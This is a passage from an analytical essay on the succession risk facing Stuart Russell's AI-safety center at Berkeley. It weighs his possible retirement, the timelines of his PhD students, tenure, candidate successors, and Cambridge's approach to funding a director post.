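The overlap could help the center, because an international association with a conference introduces it to new affiliates and donors. It could also take up its leaders' time and make the center less necessary. A donor who wants to support Russell's policy work can now give to the association instead of the center, without funding any PhD students. Neither effect appears in the public record so far.

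Stellar Moments calls Russell the association's "President pro tempore", meaning president for the time being, so the association was already treating its founder's role as temporary when it was less than two years old. The center has had the same director for ten years, and nothing in his title there suggests an end date.

### If Russell retired

Russell was born in 1962, and in the autumn of 2026 Mint still described him as the center's director. The center seems to have published no succession plan, and it has not announced that he intends to step down. American universities cannot normally force professors to retire because of their age, and many professors work into their seventies. He could easily lead the center for another decade, until he is about 74, but it would still depend on him as much as it does now.

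A retirement with notice would do little harm to Russell's current students. If he announced that he would leave in the summer of 2028, five of the six students who name only him as an adviser would have been at Berkeley for about five years or more by then, close to the usual length of a PhD. Only Karim Abdel Sadek, who began in 2025, would probably need a new main adviser. Universities also commonly let emeritus professors finish supervising their students, and sometimes let them hold grants with special permission. A sudden departure would be worse, because three or four of the six would still be in the middle of their degrees.

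At that point, tenure would help the center mainly by keeping the other professors in their jobs. Any of them could take over without risking a salary, and the center's money would presumably stay at Berkeley for the purpose its donors had named. A successor might therefore start with a reserve and a well-known name. The director of the Future of Humanity Institute could have offered a successor both, but not a faculty willing to keep hiring.

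Tenure would not make anyone want to run the center. Dragan is the closest match among the founders by subject, but she already has a demanding job. Pierson and Chang do not have tenure yet, and taking over a center is a risky use of time for an assistant professor, whose colleagues will judge her mainly on research. Jacob Steinhardt, an affiliate with a post in EECS, works on making AI systems reliable and keeping humans able to oversee them, but he co-founded a nonprofit laboratory, Transluce, in 2024. Each of them has a group under their own name and would have to believe that the center's name added something to it.

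Departmental hiring would not solve the problem by itself. EECS could fill Russell's post with a specialist in computer chips, and a department that wanted another AI professor might still prefer someone who builds more capable systems to someone who studies their risks. The university can also give the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering, the endowed title Russell holds, to an engineer in another field. A donor could offer Berkeley a new professorship in AI safety, but a department would still have to choose the person.

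Cambridge has dealt with the same problem more directly. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used a grant to fund a director's post and recruited someone from outside. A center at Berkeley could do that only for a contract job or with a department's agreement. The simplest protection for the Berkeley center would be to name a second professor as co-director while Russell is still there to introduce that person to donors. He has been its only director since August 2016, and there is no sign in the public record that anyone has been asked to share the post.
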